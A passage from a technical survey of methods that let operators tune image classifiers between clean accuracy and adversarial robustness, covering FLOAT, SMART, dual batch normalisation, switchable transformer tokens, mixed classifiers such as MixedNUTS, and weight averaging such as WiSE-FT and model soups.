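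The noise can change gradually, but the network still has to use one set of normalisation layers or the other. Kundu and colleagues tried switching as soon as $\lambda_n$ exceeds 0, as OAT does, and switching at 0.5. With the switch at 0.5, the noise grows to full strength as $\lambda_n$ rises to 0.5, drops to almost nothing just above it, and then grows again.

| $\lambda_n$ | Switch above 0 | Switch above 0.5 |
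|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clean layers, no noise | Clean layers, no noise |
| 0.2 | Adversarial layers, 0.2α | Clean layers, 0.4α |
| 0.7 | Adversarial layers, 0.7α | Adversarial layers, 0.4α |
| 1 | Adversarial layers, full α | Adversarial layers, full α |

At $\lambda_n = 0.2$, moving the switch to 0.5 raised clean accuracy by 4.95 points and lowered robust accuracy by 12.37, averaged over five datasets. An operator who mostly cares about unattacked images would want the later switch.

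The normalisation layers seem to account for much of the difference between the clean and robust modes. Kundu and colleagues attribute the sharp fall in robustness near $\lambda = 0$, in both FLOAT and OAT, to the switch between these layers. *Supplementary of FLOAT* (Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues, 2023) also shows that the learned noise strengths are generally high in the first layers and close to zero in later ones. The later layers therefore use almost the same convolution weights in both modes and differ mainly in their normalisation.

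The noise may make FLOAT harder to test. Kundu and colleagues tested it with a version of AutoAttack built for randomised defences, which suggests that the network draws new noise at inference. If so, the same image can get different answers at the same setting, and a tester would have to average over repeated runs.

### How much FLOAT saves

FLOAT has up to 1.47 times fewer parameters than OAT, and each pass through the training data was up to 1.43 times faster. Most of the time saved probably comes from attacking only half of each batch, whereas OAT attacks every image, because building the attacks is the slow part of training. Kundu and colleagues credit the speed to the absence of FiLM layers and of intermediate values of $\lambda$. But in their own measurements, ordinary adversarial training at a single fixed $\lambda$, which also has no FiLM layers, took up to 1.37 times as long as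 FLOAT.

The accuracy gains were largest on STL-10, at 6.5 points of clean accuracy and 14.5 points of robust accuracy, each at its most favourable setting. The conference version, *FLOAT* (Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues, 2023), added a test on 100 ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10 the lead over OAT was smaller. FLOAT's best clean accuracy was 95.22%, compared with 92.82% in Kundu and colleagues' run of OAT. Wang and colleagues had reported 93.68% for OAT, which would cut the lead from 2.40 points to 1.54.

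FLOAT also works with pruning, which sets weights to zero and leaves them out of the computation. The pruned version, FLOATS, repeatedly removes a fixed share of the active weights during training and reactivates some inactive ones, favouring layers whose weights are still changing quickly. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34, keeping one weight in ten reduced accuracy only slightly at both the clean and robust ends of the range.

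| Version | Weights kept | Clean / robust at λ = 0 | Clean / robust at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOAT | 100% | 94.83% / 22.52% | 89.10% / 56.71% |
| FLOATS, individual weights removed | 10% | 94.12% / 18.70% | 88.60% / 55.92% |
| FLOATS, whole channels removed | 34% | 93.84% / 17.20% | 86.87% / 53.20% |
| FLOATS at half width, individual weights removed | 21% | 94.26% / 19.10% | 88.90% / 55.44% |

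Removing individual weights saves storage, but on ordinary hardware only removing whole channels makes the network faster. The half-width version saves some storage and runs somewhat faster, and a single training run produces both it and the full-width network.

### Two sparse paths through one network

Noise has to be added to every weight, and these additions matter more when a device computes with 8-bit numbers, because a multiplication then takes only a few times as much work as an addition. In *Sparse Mixture Once-for-All Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off*, Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues (2023) reduced this work with SMART, a method that gives each mode its own subset of the weights.

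They first pruned a ResNet-18 to see which layers needed their weights. The early layers kept a large share, while the later ones kept less than half. SMART therefore leaves the early layers whole and shares them between the modes. In each later layer it applies one of two masks, $M_C$ for the clean mode and $M_A$ for the robust one, each of which zeroes half the weights:

$$\theta_C^l = \theta^l \odot M_C^l, \qquad \theta_A^l = (\theta^l + \alpha^l\eta^l)\odot M_A^l$$

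The symbol $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. SMART chooses the masks at random before training and keeps them fixed. The rest of the training follows FLOAT, with half of each batch clean and half attacked, and separate normalisation layers for the two modes. For settings between the two modes, the operator scales the noise.

Both parts of the design improved the robust mode's accuracy on CIFAR-10. When every layer of a ResNet-34 was masked and the two modes shared no weights, the robust mode correctly classified 43.20% of clean images and 9.68% of attacked ones. Leaving the first two of the four groups of layers unmasked raised these figures to 84.60% and 51.56%. Letting the masks overlap on a quarter of the weights in the later layers raised them further, to 89.04% and 57.84%. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the shared weights generalise better because they learn from both clean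 and attacked images.

The next table gives their comparison on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34. All the robust accuracies come from PGD attacks.

| | Separate networks | OAT | FLOAT | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, λ = 0 | 94.81% | 92.82% | 95.22% | 95.26% |
| Robust accuracy, λ = 0 | 0.84% | 21.72% | 21.97% | 19.36% |
| Clean accuracy, λ = 1 | 87.43% | 88.15% | 89.01% | 89.04% |
| Robust accuracy, λ = 1 | 55.72% | 53.67% | 56.31% | 57.84% |
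| Parameters, relative to one ResNet-34 | 1 per setting | 1.47 | 1 | 0.54 |

The 0.54 appears to count the weights that one mode uses. If so, the layers that both modes use in full hold about 8% of the weights. In the other layers, each mode uses half the weights and the two have a quarter of the total in common, so together they use three quarters. A device that keeps both modes ready would then store about 77% of the original weights, which makes the saving in storage about half as large as it appears in the table. The saving in computation is real, since only one mode runs at a time. SMART also needs only a little over half as many noise additions as FLOAT.

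### Separate statistics or separate scales?

OAT, FLOAT and SMART all keep two sets of normalisation layers, on the theory that clean and attacked images have different feature statistics. But each set also has its own learned scale and offset, and these might separate the modes, rather than the statistics.

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, tested this on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 that shared everything between clean and attacked images lost nearly all its robustness by the end of training. When they duplicated only the scale and offset and kept one set of statistics, it was as robust as a network with two complete normalisation layers. Networks with two other kinds of normalisation also needed separate scales and offsets. Mixed statistics can't explain this, because both kinds process each image separately and store no batch statistics.

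Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind MEMO, separated the two components more fully in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, weighting clean and attacked images equally, and tested it with PGD-10 and AutoAttack at $\epsilon = 8/255$.

| Normalisation | Mode | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
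| Dual BN: both components separate | Robust | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% |
| | Clean | 94.91% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Shared statistics, separate scale and offset | Robust | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% |
| | Clean | 94.74% | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| Separate statistics, shared scale and offset | Robust | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% |
| | Clean | 89.22% | 49.48% | 42.95% |
| Single BN: everything shared | One mode | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% |

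Separate scales and offsets nearly matched dual BN in both modes. Separate statistics alone also protected the network against AutoAttack, but the two modes barely differed. Switching from robust to clean statistics raised clean accuracy by less than four points and left robustness unchanged. An operator who wants a wide range of settings therefore needs separate scales and offsets. Separate statistics also helped less against larger perturbations. At $\epsilon = 16/255$, the robust mode scored 10.64% under AutoAttack with separate statistics alone, but 23.43% with separate scales and offsets.

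Earlier plots showed such different statistics because each layer's input depends on the scales and offsets of the layers before it, which differed between the two modes. Suppose a feature's mean is 0 for clean images in the clean mode. If attacked images raise it by 0.1 and an earlier offset in the robust mode raises it by 2, the mean for attacked images in the robust mode is 2.1. The offset causes almost all of this gap, but comparing the two means suggests that the images themselves are very different. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the statistics for both kinds of image with the same scales and offsets, the gap nearly vanished. Their criticism is of Xie and Yuille's plots, but it also weakens the evidence from OAT, which came from comparing separately trained networks that differed in all their weights.

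Zhang and colleagues also swapped components after training. When they kept the robust scales and offsets and recomputed the statistics on clean images, the model retained its robustness, at 46.55% under AutoAttack. Using the clean mode's stored statistics instead cut robustness to 9.16%. With the clean scales and offsets, the model had no robustness, whether they recomputed the statistics on clean or adversarial images. An operator who changes modes therefore has to switch the scales and offsets together with their matching statistics.

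Their explanation is that accuracy and robustness are two tasks, and a network needs some separate parameters for each. These parameters don't have to be in the normalisation layers. A network with one set of normalisation layers and two final classification layers also had a clean mode and a robust mode, although its robust mode was less accurate under AutoAttack at $\epsilon = 16/255$ (16.50%, compared with 22.51% for dual BN).

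This account doesn't explain why OAT's first version collapsed, since FiLM already gave each setting its own scales and offsets. It may have collapsed because small networks had to generate those scales and offsets for six settings, while Zhang and colleagues' network learned two independent sets directly. Neither team tested that explanation.

### Why PGD results can mislead

The last row of Zhang and colleagues' results shows that any comparison relying on PGD can mislead. Judged by PGD-10, the single-BN network looks like a better compromise than dual BN's robust mode, with five points more clean accuracy for less than two points of robustness. Under AutoAttack, it correctly classifies only 7% of attacked images, compared with 46% for dual BN. At $\epsilon = 16/255$, the single-BN network's accuracy on attacked images fell from 29.86% under PGD-10 to 0.48% under AutoAttack.

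Single BN's gap of nearly 43 points between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is unusually large. The gap was about five points for dual BN's robust mode, and also for a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training in Wang, Ye and colleagues' *Robust Alignment* (2026), which scored 51.81% under PGD-10 and 46.74% under AutoAttack. Because the gap varies so much, subtracting a fixed amount from PGD results doesn't make them reliable, and two settings can even appear in the wrong order on a curve of PGD accuracies.

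OAT's published curves use PGD and other gradient attacks. Like the network that failed, OAT has nothing to separate the clean and robust tasks within an intermediate setting. At $\lambda = 0.2$, for example, it trains on both the original and the attacked version of an image, and both pass through the same normalisation layers with the same FiLM scale and offset. OAT differs from that network in other ways, such as sharing its weights with a setting trained only on attacked images, and the 7.03% was not measured on OAT. Still, the result is a reason to run AutoAttack at each value of $\lambda$ before relying on that setting.

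FLOAT and SMART never train one setting on both kinds of image, so their robust modes are closer to dual BN's. Kundu and colleagues found that FLOAT beat separately trained networks under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with similar or better clean accuracy. They compared FLOAT with OAT only under PGD and FGSM, a one-step attack. For SMART, they reported results under the same two attacks.

### Switching a transformer with one token

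A vision transformer divides an image into patches, represents each patch as a vector called a token, and lets the tokens exchange information through many layers. It usually also has a classification token, a learned vector that does not come from the image. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a transformer with two versions of this token, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and shared all other parameters. The second token adds 768 parameters to a network of 86 million.

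The network's final layer ignores the classification token and averages the image tokens. The classification token can therefore affect the prediction only by changing how the network processes the image tokens, yet it changes the network's behaviour almost completely. The following ImageNet results use $\epsilon = 4/255$ and a 40-step PGD attack.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
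| Ordinary training | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Two tokens, clean mode | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Two tokens, robust mode | 77.69% | 49.87% |

The clean mode beat ordinary training by almost a percentage point, but the robust mode was more than six points less robust than a dedicated network. Giving attacked images slightly more weight in training raised the clean mode's accuracy to 83.76% and the robust mode's to 52.19%. Under AutoAttack combined with another strong attack, that robust mode scored 49.55% and the dedicated network 54.15%. These results are better evidence than a PGD curve, but they cover only the robust end of the range.

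To get settings in between, the operator blends the two tokens:

$$c = (1-\lambda)\,c_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,c_{\text{adv}}$$

Rebuffi and colleagues found that clean accuracy and robustness change smoothly with the blend of clean and adversarial tokens, without the jump caused by switching between normalisation layers. They also tried going 5% beyond each end of the range, which raised clean accuracy by 0.05 points at the clean end and robust accuracy by 0.07 points at the adversarial end.

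A blend also improved accuracy under some non-adversarial distribution shifts. With 10% of the adversarial token, accuracy averaged 61.23% across ImageNet and seven variants, compared with 55.84% for ordinary training. On the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, it was 70.07%, compared with 64.45%.

### Work since 2025

Recent research on adversarial robustness that an operator can adjust appears to be scarce. One example, *A Tunable Framework for Joint Trade-Off Between Accuracy and Multi-Norm Robustness* (2025), adds one module that adjusts the convolution layers and another that adjusts the normalisation layers. At inference, the operator can favour performance on clean images, dense perturbations (small changes to many pixels) or sparse perturbations (large changes to a few pixels). Having settings for both kinds of perturbation matters because a network trained against one often remains weak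 against the other. The paper reports results comparable to or better than those of existing methods, with no added delay.

Low-rank fine-tuning could provide another control. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) applies it to encoders that turn images and other kinds of data into comparable vectors. The method freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ on attacked inputs:

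$$W = W_0 + \alpha A B$$

Setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the original matrix exactly, so an operator could in principle lower $\alpha$ after training to recover clean accuracy, much as FLOAT scales down its noise. But $A$ and $B$ are trained at one value of $\alpha$, and robustness might not fall evenly as $\alpha$ decreases. The operator would have to measure robustness at each value, preferably with AutoAttack.

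Other recent work still seeks a better fixed balance between clean accuracy and robustness. *Robust Alignment* weakens the attacks on training images that lie close to a class boundary, and adds a loss that makes the network's output change more evenly between altered versions of an image. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. Both figures are higher than those of the robust mode of Zhang and colleagues' dual-BN network, but that network's clean mode is still 11 points more accurate on unattacked images.

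## Combining several models by outputs or weights

An operator can adjust a network such as OAT only if its developers trained it for that purpose. Combining models avoids this requirement, because the operator can average the outputs or, in some cases, the weights of two or more finished networks. The gain depends on how the models differ. Networks with the same training make partly different mistakes on corrupted images, but one attack can often fool them all. An accurate network and a robust one complement each other better, since each does well where the other does badly.

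### Averaging similar models

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Each network computes its class probabilities, and the ensemble averages them.

Suppose three networks each misclassify 20% of foggy photographs. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of the three are wrong on 10.4% of the photographs, so a majority vote nearly halves the error. If they all fail on the same photographs, the error stays at 20%. Real networks share some of their mistakes, so their error after voting falls between these two figures.

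Averaging can also make confidence more realistic. On a clear photograph of a dog, three networks might give "dog" probabilities of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96, which average 0.96. In fog they might give 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, which average 0.75. Disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence on the images where a mistake is most likely, even if two of the three networks remain very confident.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) compared ensembles with other ways of estimating uncertainty, using residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under 80 combinations of corruption and severity. Ensembles had the highest accuracy under shift and performed best overall on both datasets. Good calibration on ordinary validation images does not guarantee good calibration on corrupted ones, so an operator who checks a model's confidence only on clean data learns little about how far to trust it in conditions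 such as fog.

These gains don't carry over to attacks, because an attacker who has all the networks can attack their average directly:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; L\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x+\delta),\; y\right)$$

The attacker needs one perturbation that changes the networks' average output, and networks that rely on similar features tend to respond to the same perturbation. Adding a fourth or fifth network with the same weakness adds computation to each attack step but makes the attack barely harder. *CARE* (2024), which evaluates ensembles in security applications, cites earlier work in which adaptive attackers defeated them easily, and concludes that their value as a defence is still unclear. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) found that a related defence, which combines predictions for differently transformed inputs, did not provide the expected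 robustness under adaptive attacks.

A more recent defence also proved much less robust than claimed. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) combines predictions from several layers of one network, which processes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Its developers claimed a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the public code and measured 62% and 48% under AutoAttack. Their adaptive attack, with the same perturbation limit of $\epsilon = 8/255$, reduced these figures to 11% and 14%. They used only 100 test images per dataset, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

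### Mixing an accurate model with a robust one

A mixed classifier doesn't need several robust models. It combines one robust network with one that has high clean accuracy and usually no robustness at all:

$$p = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{accurate}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}$$

The operator chooses $\alpha$, the weight of the robust model, and can change it at any time without training. Any attacker can fool the non-robust model, but the damage it can do is limited because its probabilities cannot exceed 1.

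Suppose an attack has fooled the accurate model. Let $y$ be the true class and $j$ a wrong one, and write $a$ for the accurate model's probabilities and $r$ for the robust model's. The true class leads in the mixture by

$$p_y - p_j = (1-\alpha)(a_y - a_j) + \alpha\,(r_y - r_j)$$

In the worst case the accurate model gives the wrong class a probability of 1, so $a_y - a_j = -1$. If the robust model still favours the true class by a margin $m = r_y - r_j$, the lead becomes $-(1-\alpha) + \alpha m$. This is positive only if

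$$m > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

A margin can't exceed 1, so the right-hand side must be below 1, which requires $\alpha > 1/2$. If $\alpha$ is 1/2 or less, the robust model can never override a fully confident wrong answer from the accurate model.

With $\alpha = 0.75$, the required margin is 1/3. One example is an attacked photograph of a dog that the accurate model labels "cat" with complete confidence.

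| Robust model's probabilities | Margin | Mixed probability of "dog" | Mixed probability of "cat" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 0.70, cat 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.400 | Dog |
| Dog 0.55, cat 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.413 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.513 | Cat |

The robust model is right in both rows, but its margin in the second is too small to keep the mixture from being wrong. With the same numbers on an unattacked photograph of a cat, the robust model would be wrong by a margin of 0.2, but the accurate model would outweigh it and the mixture would be right.

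In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023), Bai, Anderson and colleagues prove this margin condition and use it to explain why the models' probabilities should be mixed instead of their logits, the raw scores that are converted into probabilities. Logits have no upper limit, so an attack could raise one of the accurate model's logits until it outweighed anything from the robust model. In their tests, mixing probabilities also gave a better balance of clean and robust accuracy.

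The condition can also provide a mathematical guarantee, but only if the robust model already has one. Suppose the probability of class $i$ can change by at most $L_i$ for each unit of distance that the image moves. For an image on which the robust model has margin $m$ over class $j$, no perturbation smaller than

$$\frac{m - (1-\alpha)/\alpha}{L_y + L_j}$$

can make the mixture prefer $j$. With $m = 0.8$, $\alpha = 0.75$ and both limits equal to 0.5, this distance is 0.47, compared with 0.8 for the robust model alone. Most adversarially trained networks have no such proven limits, so an operator has to estimate their margins by attacking them.

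### Why the robust model's confidence matters

A mixture can beat a simple compromise only if the robust model has high confidence when it is right under attack and low confidence when it is wrong on clean images. Bai and colleagues tested this condition on CIFAR-10 with two ResNet-18 networks. The margins below are average gaps between a model's two most probable classes.

| Model and images | Accuracy | Margin when right | Margin when wrong |
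|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, clean images | 83.53% | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| Robust, under AutoAttack | 40.75% | 0.774 | 0.553 |
| Accurate, clean images | 95.28% | 0.982 | 0.698 |
| Accurate, under AutoAttack | 0.00% | None right | 0.986 |

The robust model's median margin is 0.933 for correct answers under attack and 0.378 for mistakes on clean images. A threshold between those two values protects most of the correct answers under attack and lets the accurate model correct most of the mistakes on clean images. Setting $\alpha = 0.55$ gives a threshold of 0.82, which is within this range. With $\alpha = 0.75$ the threshold is 0.33, and more than half of the robust model's mistakes on clean images have margins too large for the accurate model to overturn.

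Measured accuracy changed as the derivation predicts. As $\alpha$ passed 0.5, the mixture's accuracy under a PGD-20 attack on the whole system rose quickly from near zero to more than 30%, about two thirds of what the robust model achieves alone. Beyond that point, clean accuracy declined much more slowly.

Bai and colleagues also compared mixing with retraining. TRADES is a form of adversarial training with a coefficient that sets the weight given to robustness, so each new balance between clean accuracy and robustness requires training a new network. They took one published TRADES network, trained three more at other values of the coefficient, and mixed the two with the lowest and highest values. At similar clean accuracy, the mixture had clearly higher PGD-20 accuracy than the two networks trained at intermediate values. At one setting, it matched the instance-adaptive training of Balaji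 and colleagues, with 89.19% clean and 53.73% robust accuracy. The mixture could then be adjusted to about 92.5% clean and 50% robust accuracy, whereas the instance-adaptive network's balance is fixed.

### Choosing the mixture for each image

A fixed $\alpha$ gives the two models the same weights on every image, although the accurate model is better on clean images and the robust one is better on most attacked images. Bai and colleagues' adaptive smoothing adds a third network, the mixing network, which computes a separate $\alpha(x)$ for each image.

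They prove that some function $\alpha(x)$ would make the mixture right whenever either model is right. The proof sets $\alpha$ to 0 when the accurate model is correct and to 1 otherwise. That rule uses the true label, so the proof doesn't show that a network can learn such a function.

The mixing network receives features from inside both classifiers, whose weights stay frozen. It trains on clean and attacked images, with a loss that measures both whether the final answer is correct and whether the mixing network favours the right model. Training on the final answer alone would work poorly because robust networks overfit their training images. One such network classified 93.01% of attacked training images correctly but only 45.55% of attacked test images. The robust model would therefore rarely fail during training, and the mixing network wouldn't learn when to give it less weight.

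This extra network gives attackers another target, because they can try to lower $\alpha(x)$ so that the mixture relies on the accurate model, which is easy to fool. Earlier researchers had reduced a similar detector's success rate almost to zero by attacking it together with the classifier. Bai and colleagues included attacks on $\alpha$ in training and tested the system against a version of AutoAttack with an added component for lowering $\alpha(x)$. On CIFAR-100, the system reached 85.21% accuracy on clean images and 38.72% under AutoAttack.

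They describe the mixing network as robust to the kinds of attack used in its training, but it may not be robust to new kinds. An operator can limit this risk by setting a minimum for $\alpha(x)$. With a minimum of 0.75, the combined model still gives the robust model's answer whenever the robust model's margin exceeds 1/3, even if an attacker fully controls the mixing network.

### MixedNUTS: reshaping confidence instead of adding a network

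*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) drops the mixing network and returns to a fixed $\alpha$. It changes the two models' confidence before mixing, which requires three extra parameters and no training.

The accurate model is as confident when an attack has fooled it as when it is right, so its confidence is of little use. MixedNUTS discards that confidence and gives a probability of 1 to the class the accurate model ranks first. The combined prediction then depends only on the robust model's margin between its own top class and that one.

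The robust model's confidence is informative, and MixedNUTS exaggerates it. For each image, the method rescales the robust model's logits $h$ to have mean 0 and variance 1, written $\mathrm{LN}(h)$, and computes

$$z = \mathrm{GELU}(\mathrm{LN}(h) + c), \qquad M(h) = s\,|z|^{p}\,\mathrm{sgn}(z)$$

GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. With a negative $c$, only classes that clearly stand out keep a substantial score. The power $p$ then increases large scores relative to small ones, and $s$ sets the overall scale. Finally, softmax turns the results into probabilities.

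This example uses ten classes with $c = -1$, $p = 3$ and $s = 0.5$, and replaces GELU with a plain cut-off at zero. In a clear case, one class has a rescaled logit of 3 and the other nine have −0.33 each. In a close case, the top two classes have 2.4 and 1.5, and the other eight have about −0.49 each.

| Case | Top scores after the transformation | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
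| Clear | 4.00 and 0 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Close | 1.37 and 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The order of the leading classes hasn't changed, so the robust model alone would give the same answers as before. But the gap between the two margins has grown from 0.41 to 0.62, which leaves a wider range of thresholds that keep the robust model's clear answers and let the accurate model overrule its close ones.

The method finds $s$, $p$, $c$ and $\alpha$ as follows:

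1. Run the robust model on labelled images and save the logits of the clean images it misclassifies.
2. Attack the robust model with a version of AutoAttack that looks for the smallest margin, and save the logits of the attacked images it still gets right.
3. Try eight values each of $s$, $p$ and $c$, 512 combinations in all, and compute the transformed margins of both groups.
4. For each combination, find the margin $q$ that a chosen share $\beta$ of the correct attacked images reach or exceed.
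5. Count the clean mistakes whose margins also reach $q$. The accurate model cannot be relied on to correct these.
6. Keep the combination with the fewest such mistakes, and set $\alpha = 1/(1+q)$, so that the threshold $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ equals $q$.

The attack on 1,000 images takes about an hour on one graphics processor for CIFAR-100 and nearly three for ImageNet. The search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop. To change the balance, the operator picks a new $\beta$ and repeats only the search, because the saved logits don't depend on $\beta$. A lower $\beta$ raises clean accuracy but reduces accuracy under attack.

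The resulting $\alpha$ can understate the accurate model's influence. On CIFAR-100 it is 0.986, so the accurate model can overrule the robust model only when the robust model's margin is below 0.014. But the transformation pushes the margins of uncertain predictions close to zero, so the accurate model can still overrule about half of the robust model's mistakes on clean inputs on CIFAR-100 and a third on CIFAR-10. These shares barely change if the transformation leaves out GELU and uses a higher power, so the power seems to account for most of the effect.

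### What the mixtures gained

The next table gives the MixedNUTS results under an adaptive version of AutoAttack, at $\epsilon = 8/255$ for the CIFAR datasets. The component models come from other research groups.

| Dataset | Accurate model: clean / attacked | Robust model: clean / attacked | MixedNUTS: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% / 0% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
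| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% / 0% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% / 0% | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy over the robust model and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy. Adaptive smoothing, with the same two models, gained 9.99 points and lost 3.95. If all errors are equally harmful, the best choice depends on the share of inputs that attackers alter:

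| Share of inputs under attack | Choice with the fewest errors on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| Below about 14% | The accurate model alone |
| 14% to 41% | Adaptive smoothing |
| 41% to 90% | MixedNUTS |
| Above 90% | The robust model alone |

The boundary at 41% is the least certain because the two methods were tested against different adaptive attacks. The case for mixing rather than using the robust model alone is much stronger, since few services expect attackers to alter nine in ten inputs.

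The setting $\beta$ is a target for robust accuracy that MixedNUTS can miss. With $\beta = 98.5\%$, MixedNUTS should keep 42.03% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, but the measured figure is 0.23 points lower. The shortfalls on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are 0.29 and 0.46 points. The search attacks only the robust model, before the transformation, so it can miss perturbations that work better against the complete system.

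Testing that system takes care because it gives the accurate model's first choice a probability of 1, which leaves an attacker no gradient to follow. Bai and colleagues built a smooth stand-in for the mixture and used its gradients to attack the real one. When the stand-in omitted a path around the logit transformation, measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 41.80% to 42.97%, and the gradient-free Square Attack succeeded on 12 images where the gradient attacks had failed. With the path included, Square Attack succeeded on no additional images. This is good evidence that the robustness does not depend on hidden gradients.

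The mixture's advantage could also come from the extra capacity of having two networks. To test this, Bai and colleagues trained a single TRADES network as large as the mixture, and it did no better than the smaller original. Extra capacity alone is therefore not enough, but they suspect that the training schedule did not suit the larger size, so a better large network remains possible.

### Averaging weights

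A mixed classifier has to run both networks on every image. Averaging their weights produces a single network that needs no more compute than either one, but this usually fails. For example, suppose a network with two hidden units computes $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$, which equals $x$, and a second network computes the same function with the two units in the opposite order. In the averaged network, each hidden unit has an input weight of $(1-1)/2 = 0$, so the output is 0 for every input. Two networks trained from different random starting points tend to have this problem in millions of weights, and their average classifies no better than chance.

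Networks can usually be averaged if they started from the same trained model, because fine-tuning (a further, shorter round of training) leaves corresponding weights in corresponding roles. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, built a method called WiSE-FT on this fact. They began with CLIP, which can classify images without training on the particular task. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its accuracy there but lowers it on images of other kinds. WiSE-FT averages the original weights $\theta_0$ with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

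$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

They tested the result on ImageNet and five shifted versions of it. One is a newly collected copy of the test set, and the other four contain, respectively, artistic renditions, sketches, objects in varied scenes, and photographs that an earlier network misclassified.

| Weights | ImageNet | Average over five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
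| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Equal average, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model beat both networks on both measures. The explanation resembles the one for mixed classifiers. If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the weights is exactly equivalent to averaging the two models' class scores. In that case, Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model is more confident on ImageNet and the original is more confident on most shifted images, so each tends to determine the combined prediction where it is more accurate. The equivalence no longer holds when fine-tuning changes every layer, and they leave a full explanation of that case open.

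Accuracy also improved on six further shifts, including satellite images from other regions and consecutive video frames. It was 1.7 to 23.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model's, while accuracy on the original task fell by at most 0.3 points. An equal average was close to the best choice in most experiments, and Wortsman and colleagues recommend it to anyone who doesn't know what shift to expect.

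WiSE-FT also protects against losses of robustness that ordinary validation on ImageNet can't reveal. Two fine-tuning runs with different learning rates differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift.

### Soups of robust models

WiSE-FT addresses natural shifts. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, applied weight averaging to adversarial robustness as well. A "model soup" is a weighted sum of several networks' weights:

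$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\theta^{i}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

Croce and colleagues made all the models they combined from one adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, they trained a network against one type of attack, then fine-tuned copies for ten epochs against others. Each type limits either the largest change to any pixel ($\ell_\infty$), the overall size of the change ($\ell_2$), or the sum of all changes ($\ell_1$), which permits large changes to a few pixels. On ImageNet, they fine-tuned for three epochs or fewer, and trained one copy on clean images only. The starting network had to be robust already, because brief fine-tuning does not work well from an ordinary one.

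Changing the weights $w_i$ moved the soup smoothly between types of robustness, and between clean and robust accuracy. Some soups were more robust to an attack than the network trained specifically against it. On ImageNet, the soup with the best $\ell_\infty$ robustness gave the original network a weight slightly above 1 and the copy fine-tuned against $\ell_2$ attacks a negative weight.

The best soup on CIFAR-10 withstood all three attacks on 42.0% of images, compared with 47.2% for a network trained on all three together. Croce and colleagues measured robustness mostly with 40 steps of AutoPGD, which is only one component of AutoAttack, so an operator should test any soup with the full AutoAttack before using it.

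They also used soups to adapt to natural shifts. They combined four vision transformers, three robust to different attacks and one fine-tuned on clean images. They tried 460 combinations with weights between −0.4 and 1.4 and chose the best using about 1,000 labelled images from each test set. The figures are averages over ImageNet and seven variants.

| Model | Networks run per image | Average accuracy |
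|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 55.84% |
| Adversarial training | 1 | 56.09% |
| Averaged outputs of those two networks | 2 | 58.99% |
| Averaged outputs of the four ingredients | 4 | 60.02% |
| One soup for all eight test sets | 1 | 59.46% |
| A separate soup for each test set | 1 | 64.24% |

A single soup came within 0.6 points of running all four networks, using a quarter of the computation. It did not beat the best conditional network, Rebuffi and colleagues' transformer with two switchable tokens, which averaged 61.23% on the same test sets.

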